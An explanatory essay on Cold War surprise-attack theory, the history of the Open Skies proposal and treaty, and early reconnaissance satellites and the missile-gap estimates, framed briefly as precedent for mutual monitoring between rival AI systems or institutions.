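# Cold War reconnaissance satellites and Open Skies as precedents for mutual monitoring between AI rivals

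## Why might rivals who both prefer peace hide their strength or strike first?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union learned to watch each other's nuclear forces from satellites, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with that monitoring. Their experience bears on when being able to watch a rival makes an attack less likely. This question arises for any two parties that could badly hurt each other, including AI rivals, meaning competing AI systems or competing institutions whose decisions AI systems make. The Cold War writers had governments in mind, so each application of their arguments to AI is an inference that needs its own support.

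By the mid-1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers, though the Soviet Union had far fewer. By the end of the decade both were building intercontinental missiles, which cut the flight time from hours to about thirty minutes. American planners remembered Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and feared a nuclear version of it. The Soviet government restricted travel, censored the press and published almost nothing about its weapons, so Washington had to guess how many bombers and missiles it had. Moscow could learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, but not whether a president would use them.

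Each side worried about a first strike, an attack meant to destroy its forces before it could use them. Each also worried about whether it had a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its forces would survive such an attack to retaliate. Even a force that could flatten the rival's cities might not survive a first strike if it were kept on a few open airfields.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

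In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where it opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot. Because whoever fires first has the advantage, either man may shoot even if he has no quarrel with the other.

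Schelling tried to model how two rivals' fears of surprise attack could feed on each other until one of them fires, but his first model did not produce that effect. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, through madness or accident, and let both players know both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to surprise −0.5. With a 20 per cent chance of irrational attack on each side, both still do best by holding back. With an 80 per cent chance on even one side, both attack. The threshold with these payoffs is 50 per cent, and fear does not build up gradually towards it. Below it, "He thinks that I think" reasoning adds nothing, because each player can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack.

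That result assumes that both sides can see the basic dangers. Schelling made this assumption because otherwise each side would have to guess at the other's guesses, without end. The superpowers of the 1950s did have to guess in this way, which is one reason to think that information about a rival could be very valuable.

The gradual spiral does appear once Schelling adds an imperfect warning system. Radar operators can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. If they require less evidence before sounding the alarm, they will miss fewer attacks but start more wars by mistake. A government that grows more afraid has reason to accept more false alarms. Its rival then faces a greater danger of accidental attack and has reason to do the same. Both would be safer if both required more evidence, but an agreement to do so is hard to enforce because a visitor who inspects the radar cannot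 see how long a commander will wait to be sure.

### The security dilemma

Schelling's players have minutes or hours to act, but the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) considers the earlier years, when governments decide what to build. His security dilemma is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Whatever Britain intended, such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, and no higher authority could guarantee that it never would.

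Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the weapons look the same. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and in a crisis they have the same reason to strike first. In the nuclear version, two countries aim vulnerable weapons at each other's vulnerable weapons. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for a clearer sign of danger instead of acting on an ambiguous one.

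Governments also tend to assume that everyone else knows their intentions, which makes the problem worse. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, agreeing with a senator in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

### Why a peaceful country might hide

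Hide-or-strike pressure is the incentive to hide one's strength or attack first, because a rival who sees you or outpaces you may attack. The burglar story explains the incentive to strike first. Hiding is just as rational and comes from the same vulnerability.

Schelling argued that as missiles become more accurate, concrete no longer provides enough protection. If the enemy can destroy whatever it can find, the remaining defence is concealment. Even a temporary weakness becomes dangerous if a rival can observe it. Hurricane winds once disabled a very large share of the B-36 bombers that were then America's main means of retaliation. It would have been of little use to the Soviet government to know that storms can ground aircraft, but if it had known the date and the number of aircraft disabled, it would have known that it had a few days to attack with much less risk of retaliation.

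The country with fewer weapons may be the less threatening of two rivals, but it has the stronger reason to hide them because a small force is easier to cripple once exposed. Schelling assumes that a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. An attacker then needs slightly more than 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below that level, but more than 2,400 to do the same to a force of 800.

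A country that hides its weakness also frightens its rival. The rival cannot tell whether the country has ten missiles or a thousand, and a cautious rival will plan for the larger number. The secretive country cannot prove that it is weak or peaceful, and saying so does little to help. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Jervis recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assured President Kennedy that his government understood perfectly well that it could not attack the United States successfully. He meant to remove any reason for an American pre-emptive strike, but an aggressor trying to gain time could have written the same thing.

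Schelling therefore distinguished between using inspection to catch a country that is hiding preparations for an attack and using it to help a peaceful country prove that it isn't preparing one. The second should be easier because the country being inspected is helping. For example, radar can track bombers more easily when their crews are willing to be seen. Still, a peaceful country takes a risk by opening itself to view. Doing so removes fear as a motive for its rival to attack, but may also show the rival an opportunity to attack.

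### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these motives trade off. Suppose a government must choose between striking and waiting, and its rival will strike with probability p. The losses below are illustrative.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 0 | V = 100 |
| **Government strikes** | F = 30 | B = 65 |

Peace is the best outcome. Even a successful attack means a loss of 30, because some of the rival's weapons may survive and other countries will not forgive the attack. The worst outcome is to wait and be attacked.

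Waiting has an expected cost of pV. Striking has an expected cost of pB + (1 − p)F. Striking is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (V − B + F)

which is 30/65, or 0.46. At p = 0.4 waiting costs 40 and striking costs 44, so the government waits. At p = 0.5 waiting costs 50 and striking 47.5, and a government that wants nothing except peace now does better by starting a war.

The government is weighing two possible losses, which Schelling explains in a footnote to a more general version of the formula. F is the loss from attacking a rival who would have left it alone. V − B, here 35, is the loss from holding back when the rival was going to attack.

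Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), another RAND paper, called this threshold the "critical risk". He used benefits instead of costs, but the expression is the same. He worried that very vulnerable forces make the critical risk low, and that every warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signals. If the threshold were low enough, one of those signals could make an attack look sensible. The algebra would also apply to two AI rivals, but only if their costs ranked in the same order, which depends on facts about AI and can't be settled by Cold War theory.

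### Three things that watching can change

Monitoring means collecting information about what a rival has or does. Verification means using that information to judge whether the rival is keeping an agreement. In the 1950s the superpowers had plenty to monitor, but almost nothing to verify because no agreement limited their nuclear weapons. Even without verification, monitoring can change the numbers in the example, and in opposite directions.

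Evidence of calm lowers p. If photographs show bombers parked without crews and no unusual movement at the missile sites, a government that had put the chance of attack at 0.5 might revise it to 0.2. The expected loss is then 20 from waiting and 37 from striking. The threshold has not changed, but the government is further below it. How far a government can rely on such evidence depends on the time available. Slow inspection works mostly by finding nothing suspicious over many months. Schelling pointed out that in a crisis nobody can wait that long, and each side needs positive proof of what the other's forces are doing at that moment.

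Warning can lower V, the cost of waiting while the rival strikes, because aircraft that take off in time are no longer targets. If warning reduces V from 100 to 70, the threshold rises to 30/35, or 0.86, and the government can strongly fear an attack and still prefer to wait. If V fell to 65, the same as B, the threshold would be 1. Ellsberg noted this limiting case, in which a side has no reason to strike first even when it is certain that an attack is coming.

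The benefit depends on what a government can do with the warning. If its only useful response is to launch its own attack sooner, V does not change and a false alarm means war. Schelling also worried about fatigue. Bombers kept in the air eventually run low on fuel and their crews tire, so an enemy can wait until they are back on the ground. A force that is always safe, in hardened silos or in submarines that nobody can find, raises the threshold more dependably, without any need to observe the rival.

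Each side should want the other to have a nuclear force that can survive a first strike. According to Jervis, some American analysts argued around 1960 that hardened Soviet missiles would be good for both countries, because a Soviet government confident that its missiles would survive an attack would have less reason to rush to launch them. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960, presented this kind of cooperation with an enemy as part of a sensible military policy, not a renunciation of it.

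Monitoring that shows where a rival's weapons are lowers F, because a first strike destroys more of them and leaves fewer for retaliation. If F falls from 30 to 10, the threshold drops to 10/45, or 0.22. American satellites supplied this kind of knowledge about the small Soviet missile force in 1961. Once others can find its weapons, the rival also stands to lose more by waiting, say 130 instead of 100, which lowers its threshold from 0.46 to 0.32. Each government then has more reason to strike and can see that the other does too, so p is likely to rise on both sides.

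Ellsberg analyzed a similar case, a US proposal to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would add to American striking power if the United States struck first, but Soviet weapons could easily destroy them if it waited. Following the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, he concluded that the deployment would lower both governments' critical risk, the probability of an enemy attack above which each would prefer to strike first. He thought it might therefore make a Soviet attack more likely.

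A single photograph can have more than one of these effects. A picture that shows bombers parked on an airfield also shows where the airfield is. Suppose a government puts p at 0.4 and therefore waits. New photographs reassure it, which lowers p to 0.3, but they also improve its targeting, which lowers F to 10. The expected loss is now 30 from waiting and 26.5 from striking, so the government is more willing to attack its rival even though it fears it less. This seems to be the strongest reason for doubting that transparency is good in itself. Whether transparency has a calming effect depends on whether the forces it reveals could survive an attack once their location is known.

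In the 1950s, both sides relied on vulnerable weapons. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if the leaders had fully understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### What the model leaves out

The example treats each government as a single person. Ellsberg listed ways this could fail, including impulsive leaders, poor coordination and subordinates who act without authority. Better information in the capital does not stop an officer from launching on his own. There may also be more than two parties. Schelling considered third countries that might provoke a war between the other two, and anyone who needs a sensitive alarm against a third enemy will be slower to relax it for the sake of the second.

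In the example the costs are known, but real rivals have to estimate them. European governments in 1914 thought that whoever attacked first would gain a decisive advantage. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but the belief had already driven the mobilisations. A rival's decision depends on its estimate of F, which is harder to photograph than its weapons.

Finally, the example contains a single decision, whereas real governments can usually wait a day and look again. This favours waiting, provided that the forces will still be there tomorrow. It also means that no observation is final. Jervis wrote that inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of coming dangers, but even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will not later become aggressive and acquire the means to act on it.

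## Why was Open Skies refused in 1955 and accepted in 1992?

In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva for the first such summit since 1945. On 21 July President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The plan became known as Open Skies. Eisenhower wanted the flights to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret, and he hoped disarmament would follow.

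### Where the offer came from

In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how the country could protect itself against surprise attack. The panel reported in February 1955 that Washington had too few hard facts about Soviet forces and needed new ways to collect them. Eisenhower had already acted on some of its members' advice. In November 1954 he authorised thirty "high performance aircraft", according to intelligence papers published by the U.S. State Department. These were U-2s, spy planes that could fly higher than Soviet fighters.

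The separate idea of asking for Soviet permission to fly took shape in June 1955 at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. Nelson Rockefeller, who advised Eisenhower on psychological strategy, had assembled a panel of academics and officials to suggest what the United States might propose at Geneva. The economist Walt Rostow chaired the panel, and the U.S. State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* lists the letter he sent to Rockefeller in that role. The panel's suggestions included mutual aerial inspection. Some readers in Washington were unimpressed. Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso (1955) complained in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the report's good points.

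At Geneva, Eisenhower made the offer look like a sudden inspiration, although the State and Defense departments and his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, had been considering aerial inspection for some time. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had explained the reason for the pretence the day before, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955). Dulles feared a leak and did not want to consult the British and French in advance, so he insisted that nobody in Washington hint at any planning. Two or three trusted members of Congress could know, so that they would be ready to express approval. Half a century later, *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), a history for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, still said that there was no record of any major preparation.

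### An unequal trade

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, responded politely at the conference. But the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, held the real power in the delegation, and Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told him after the session that the plan was a plot to spy on the Soviet Union. Bulganin's answer to the Soviet parliament on 4 August, which Dunay and colleagues quote, was milder. He said that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked, and that the plan ignored their forces in other countries.

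Bulganin's point about size is hard to square with Khrushchev's complaint, because aircraft that could never find what the Soviet government wanted to hide would have been of little use for spying. Bulganin's point about foreign bases was better. The US Strategic Air Command had well over a thousand bombers, but most were medium-range B-47s that needed aerial refuelling or airfields closer to the Soviet Union, in countries such as Britain and Morocco. Soviet flights over the United States would have missed those airfields. The Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach America, and it kept them on its own territory, where American flights could have photographed them.

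Khrushchev was also right that the flights would have worked as espionage. Dulles wrote in his telegram that the military advisers agreed the United States would learn more than the Soviets, and that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. Soviet officers could already read about American bases in the press, so with equal access Moscow would have given up much of its secrecy for a modest amount of new information.

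That secrecy hid a real weakness. The arms control scholar Allan Krass, whom Dunay and colleagues quote, argued that in 1955 the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked an accurate list of targets. Open Skies photographs would have provided that list. In the earlier example's terms, they would have lowered F, the American loss from striking a rival that was going to wait.

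In return, regular flights over American bomber bases might have given the Soviet government some reassurance that no attack was being prepared. But the plan left out many of the most important bases, and warning of an attack is of limited use to a country whose own bombers may not take off in time. Even a Soviet government that had no plans to attack had good reasons to refuse, so the refusal was poor evidence of aggressive plans.

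The Soviet Union was willing to accept some inspection. In May 1955 it had proposed guarding against surprise attack by placing observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields to look out for large troop movements. These observers would have seen only what passed their posts, so they would have revealed much less than aerial photography. In a 1956 statement in the online collection Nuclear Secrecy, Eisenhower recalled accepting such ground teams on condition that there was aerial inspection too. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had meanwhile offered to consider aerial photography "at the concluding stage" of disarmament, according to a US chronology published by the human-rights group ICAAD.

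The two governments therefore disagreed as much about whether inspection or disarmament should come first as about inspection itself. Opening up first would expose the Soviet Union's weakness at once, and the disarmament might never follow. If disarmament came first, the United States would have to reduce its forces on the word of a closed country. Neither government could easily accept the other's preferred order without trusting the other side.

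### Did Washington expect a refusal?

Krass thought the Americans made the offer knowing that the Soviet Union would reject it, and Dunay and colleagues find this plausible. They also cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who believed that Eisenhower's fear of surprise attack was genuine but that the offer was part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace proposals. Dulles was frank that he hoped the proposal would take away the propaganda advantage Moscow had gained from the slogan "ban the bomb", and it had some success. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted by 56 to 7 for a resolution that gave Eisenhower's plan priority in the disarmament talks, alongside the Soviet plan for ground posts.

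The claim that the offer was only propaganda is harder to support. Dulles did not predict a refusal in his telegram, and the intelligence that appealed to his military advisers would have arrived only if the Soviet Union had accepted. More likely, the administration had found a proposal that would help it either way, since it would get photographs if the Soviet Union accepted, and a refusal would embarrass Moscow.

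Washington would still get photographs if Moscow refused. The U-2 made its first test flight about two weeks after Eisenhower proposed Open Skies. The Air Force also had a project, Genetrix, to send cameras across the Soviet bloc under balloons. The State Department received a request to help with it on 28 June, more than three weeks before Eisenhower's offer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the operation.

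### Flights without permission

A U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Soviet radar tracked it, but no fighter could climb high enough to intercept it. Photographs from that summer's flights showed far fewer heavy bombers than the US Air Force had predicted. Secrecy had protected the small Soviet bomber force, but it had also led the Americans to overestimate its size and build weapons to counter it.

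U-2s made about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union in the next four years. The flights gave Washington some of what Open Skies would have provided, but Soviet leaders received no photographs in return. They also learned that their air defences could not stop an American aircraft over their cities, and they could not tell a camera plane from one carrying a bomb until it had passed.

Negotiators tried again to reach an agreement on surprise attack. Before they met, US officials studied what inspectors could contribute. Their report, released by the National Security Archive (1958), includes a CIA paper on authenticating messages from inspectors inside the Soviet Union. Without authentication, the United States could not rely on an inspector's report that all was calm, because the Soviet government might have written it.

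Experts from five Western and five communist countries met in Geneva in November 1958 and went home in December without an agreement. Each side had again proposed to inspect mainly what it feared in the other. The Western delegations wanted to make a technical study of the weapons that might deliver a surprise attack and the instruments that could detect one. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss political measures, including cuts to foreign forces in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. It did offer aerial photography, but the zone it proposed in Europe extended only about 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the blocs. Measured from the border between the two German states, that zone would have covered most of America's European allies and little more than the edge of the Soviet Union.

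On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, deep inside Russia. The US government claimed that it was a weather research aircraft until Khrushchev produced the wreckage and the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, who had survived. The Paris summit later that month collapsed when Eisenhower refused to apologise. He stopped the flights over the Soviet Union, but in August the United States recovered the first film from its Corona reconnaissance satellites. The Open Skies proposal was not revived for nearly three decades.

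### The revival

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. He wanted the allies on both sides to take part, as the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, had urged. Bush presented it partly as a test of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who would find it hard to reconcile another refusal with his policy of *glasnost*, or openness. This time the United States also had to consider what it would reveal, because foreign aircraft would photograph its territory. Dunay and colleagues report that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies concluded they could tolerate one Warsaw Pact flight a week if they had enough notice.

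Canada and Hungary tested the procedure in January 1990, when a Canadian aircraft flew over Hungary. Talks among the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries opened in Ottawa the next month but ended without agreement. The Soviet negotiators wanted to close some areas, citing national security, and to allow only low-resolution radar. A second round in Budapest also ended without agreement.

The Soviet Union's handling of another treaty gave the smaller countries a stronger reason to persist. In November 1990 the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons west of the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,000 of these weapons out of the area the treaty would cover. Inspectors could not follow them there, and most signatories had no satellites to look for them, but Open Skies flights could cover all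 Soviet territory.

The talks remained stuck until hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. When negotiators met in Vienna that September, the Soviet delegates had no new instructions but behaved as though they were about to receive them. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and Russia took over its seat. Foreign ministers signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

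Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified the treaty only in 2000 and 2001, so it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. Before then, its signatories made nearly 400 test flights, including some over the White House, Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos.

### The cost of being seen

By 1992 American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for three decades, so an aircraft could reveal much less than it could have in 1955. The information was also less dangerous to reveal. In the mid-1950s a target list might have let the United States destroy most of the Soviet bomber force, but by 1992 such a list would not have let it destroy missiles in submarines at sea or on mobile launchers.

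These changes made it less risky for Moscow to be observed, but they don't explain why it agreed when it did. The Soviet Union had lived with satellites and had its own submarines since the 1960s, yet it kept refusing. At the 1984–86 Stockholm conference on monitoring military exercises, a Soviet delegate was still condemning inspection flights as legalised spying. Twenty days before the conference ended, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, arrived and accepted inspection from both the air and the ground. Soviet weapons had not become any less vulnerable in those few months. Dunay and colleagues think the most likely cause was Gorbachev's victory in a struggle within the leadership. It looks as though secure forces made the risks of openness tolerable, and a government that wanted better relations with the West then chose to accept them.

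The terms had also improved for Moscow since Bulganin complained about foreign bases. The treaty covered the territory of America's European allies, so Russia could photograph American bases in Germany, Italy and Britain. Soviet negotiators failed to get American bases in countries outside the treaty, such as the Philippines, included.

The benefits of aerial observation had also shrunk. According to Wallner's *Das Open Skies Regime*, late in the talks, countries that no longer thought a surprise attack very likely increasingly resisted NATO's wish for a tight timetable and did not want to pay for it. Eisenhower had hoped that openness would make two frightened enemies less afraid. The countries that signed in 1992 were already much less afraid, so the treaty is weak evidence that his plan would have worked.

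### From request to photograph

When Germany and Russia both belonged to the treaty, Germany first needed a share of Russia's quota if it wanted to photograph a Russian tank depot. Under the full quotas, Russia and Belarus, which counted as one member, had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did the United States. Germany had to accept up to 12 and Portugal up to 2. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Treaty on Open Skies* explains that a member could not make more flights than it had to accept, or use more than half of any other member's quota. Members divided up the flights every autumn, and in the first negotiations almost all of them wanted to fly over Russia or Ukraine.

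Germany then had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge the request and to say whether it would admit the German aircraft or provide one of its own, which negotiators called the taxi option. The Soviet military had insisted on this option because it feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. Western governments insisted that the host's aircraft carry the full set of permitted sensors.

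When the Germans landed, Russian specialists could inspect the aircraft and its equipment. Crews could remove the sensor covers only from outside the aircraft, so nobody could take pictures on the way in. The Germans handed over their route at least 24 hours before the observation flight. The route could pass over any part of Russia, including closed military areas, except a strip 10 kilometres wide along the border with any country outside the treaty. The Russians had very little scope to demand changes. The treaty set a maximum distance for each flight and banned circling over a target. The Germans had to finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving.

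Russian officers flew with the German crew and could see which sensors they used. The treaty capped what those sensors could show:

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Film and video cameras | 30 centimetres | Whether a vehicle was a car, a truck or a tank |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat from vehicles and factories, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 metres | Buildings, airports and ships, even through cloud |

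The crew could not transmit images from the air. After landing, technicians developed the film and the Russians received a copy. Every other member received a report of the flight and could buy the images. The Soviet Union had demanded equal access to the information, although some of the other negotiators were unenthusiastic about the idea.

About a week would normally pass between Germany's first notice and its crew's departure with the film. That gave the host time to hide vehicles, and made the photographs of little use for targeting anything that moved. They could still help an attacker find a runway or a silo, although satellites had usually found it already. The delay also made the flights too slow to warn of a missile attack, which would take half an hour. They were better suited to detecting a build-up of tanks and troops over several weeks, which is what most European members had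 to fear from a neighbour.

### Who needed the flights?

Countries without reconnaissance satellites gained the most. Most members did not own a suitable aircraft, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), but they could share other members' flights or buy the images. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*, Ukraine's foreign ministry described aerial monitoring as an important source of information while the country resisted Russian aggression. If a government distrusted American satellite pictures, or Washington had not shared them, it could look at film that the crew had taken while Russian officers watched.

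The researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), said the treaty was unique because people from both countries could sit in the same aircraft. As a result, officers from Russia and NATO countries dealt with one another regularly. This contact may have built some personal trust, though nobody has shown that it changed a government's decision.

The United States and Russia already had satellites with better cameras. Open Skies flights gave Washington unclassified pictures that it could share with allies, and sometimes a way to send a political message. In December 2018 an American crew flew over Ukraine at Ukraine's request, and the US government publicly described the flight as a sign of its commitment to Ukraine's defence. Russia gained the right to fly over the United States, but only 14 per cent of its flights went there, according to The Wilson Quarterly's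 *Closing the Open Skies* (2021). The rest went over Canada and Europe, where it could also photograph American bases.

### How the treaty came apart

Members made more than 1,500 flights in the treaty's first two decades, but disputes over a few small areas did much to weaken it. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. It argued that this put both outside the treaty, and from 2010 it refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with them. Georgia, which regarded both regions as its own territory, stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012. The dispute blocked agreement on later flight quotas, so no regular flights took place in 2018.

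Another dispute was over flights above Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish flight reportedly flew back and forth over it on an unusually long route, and Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres, citing the safety of civilian air traffic. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

A more basic weakness was that every flight needed the host's cooperation. In April 2014, during Russia's intervention in Ukraine, Russia cancelled an American flight that would have photographed its territory, US officials told reporters. In February 2016, Turkey refused a Russian flight near the Syrian border and over airfields that NATO aircraft were using. NTI records both cases. Each time, the host blocked the flight when the other side had an unusually strong reason to look.

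In 2016 three Republican committee chairmen in Congress revived Khrushchev's complaint about espionage. They accused Russia of using the treaty to expand its spying and urged President Barack Obama to keep out its new digital cameras, but his administration allowed them. Donald Trump's administration later argued that Russian flights over critical infrastructure were an unacceptable risk and that American satellites took better pictures. In May 2020 it announced that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian violations, and the country left the treaty that November. President Joe Biden had criticised the decision as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin.

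Russia now faced an unequal trade of its own, because it could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass on what they saw. Russia asked the remaining members for a new commitment not to share images with outsiders, and they declined. *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (Isachenkov, 2021) reports that President Vladimir Putin signed the law on withdrawal in June 2021. Russia left in December and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months later.

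The treaty still has 32 members, according to OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Belarus is one of them, but it relied on Russian aircraft and now has none. In BelTA's *MFA* (2025), a Belarusian diplomat said the US and Russian withdrawals had removed 80 per cent of the territory the treaty covered. The diplomat also said Germany and Romania would not discuss how Belarus might use an observation aircraft. The German government told the Bundestag that Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025.

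These flights keep crews in practice and may be useful after a flood or in a future crisis, but they no longer let Europe's main military rivals observe each other. Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German flight over the country for May 2026 (Avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo*, 2026) and a Romanian one for September (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*, 2026), and both times told residents there was no cause for alarm.

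## What did reconnaissance satellites reveal, and whom did it make safer?

In August 1960, less than four months after the Soviet Union shot down Powers's U-2, an American satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird. The satellite was part of Corona, a secret programme that the CIA and the Air Force ran under the cover of a scientific project called Discoverer. Within about a year, the photographs helped convince Washington that it had far less to fear from Soviet missiles than it had thought. They also helped American planners see how few targets they would have to hit if they struck first.

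### How the film reached Washington

A Corona satellite took off from California and passed close to both poles. As the Earth turned beneath it, each orbit crossed a different part of the Soviet Union. Its camera swept from side to side and exposed long strips of film, which wound into a capsule at the front of the satellite. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) explains that the designers returned the film itself, instead of sending the pictures down by radio, to avoid losing detail in transmission.

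At the end of the mission the satellite released its film capsule, and a small rocket slowed it enough to fall out of orbit. A shield protected the film from the heat of re-entry, a parachute opened over the Pacific near Hawaii, and an Air Force plane trailing hooks tried to snag the parachute in mid-air. The film then went to a Kodak laboratory for developing and on to Washington, where photo-interpreters studied it through magnifiers on a light table.

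The early satellites stayed in orbit for about a day, and it could take several more days to move and develop the film, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. Later satellites carried more film and stayed up longer, so the capsule carrying a picture taken on the first day might not come down for a week or more.

The United States used Corona satellites to find targets and, from 1963, Gambit satellites to photograph them in more detail. Hexagon satellites, first launched in 1971, did both. The table uses figures that the US government has declassified.

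| | Corona (1960–72) | Gambit (1963–84) | Hexagon (1971–84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | About 12 metres at first, under 2 metres by the end | 60–90 centimetres at first, finer later | 60–90 centimetres |
| Width of ground in one picture | About 190 km on the last model | About 22 km on the first model | Up to about 690 km |
| Film capsules | One, later two | One, later two | Four |
| Time in orbit before film came down | About a day at first, later a week or more | Up to about a week at first | About a week per capsule on early missions |

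In images with a resolution of 12 metres, a bomber was little more than a smudge. An interpreter could still recognise a Soviet missile complex of 1960 without seeing any missiles, because its railway line, roads, housing and anti-aircraft sites formed a pattern spread over many kilometres.

The Soviet Union had no working reconnaissance satellite until 1962. Its Zenit satellites used the same basic spacecraft that had carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit, with cameras in place of the cosmonaut. The whole cabin came down by parachute on Soviet territory, so technicians recovered the cameras along with the film. The first launch failed in December 1961, and the second, announced as Kosmos 4, returned pictures the following April. Published accounts say the first model had a resolution of 10 to 15 metres and a later one, with a longer lens, had a resolution of a metre or two. The Soviet Union and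 then Russia launched several hundred Zenits before the programme ended in 1994.

Moscow had less to learn from satellites. The photographs would have let Soviet officers check what the American press reported, locate silos and airfields more exactly, and look for large military movements. It is much harder to establish what Soviet leaders concluded from them. Muszyński-Sulima notes that most of the Russian archives remain closed, so his case that satellites calmed the rivalry rests almost entirely on American evidence.

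### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had a working one. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the missiles were in mass production, and CIA analysts accepted the claim that June. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

The evidence already fit poorly with a large Soviet missile programme. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between late 1958 and July 1959, but by August it had counted only 15. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), analysts then used the American missile programme to estimate that a large Soviet one might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no sign of them. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed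 about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan.

The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places, and nobody could disprove this while much of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. The disagreement mattered because the Air Force expected the Soviets to have enough missiles by mid-1961 to cripple most American bomber bases in one salvo. The CIA expected them to reach that point just a few months after that.

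The table shows how the estimates changed. The analysts counted launchers, because a missile without one cannot be fired. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter, from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and from the agencies' joint estimate of September 1961.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority, for 1961 | Air Force, for 1961 | CIA or majority, for mid-1963 | Air Force, for mid-1963 |
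|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | | 91 | |

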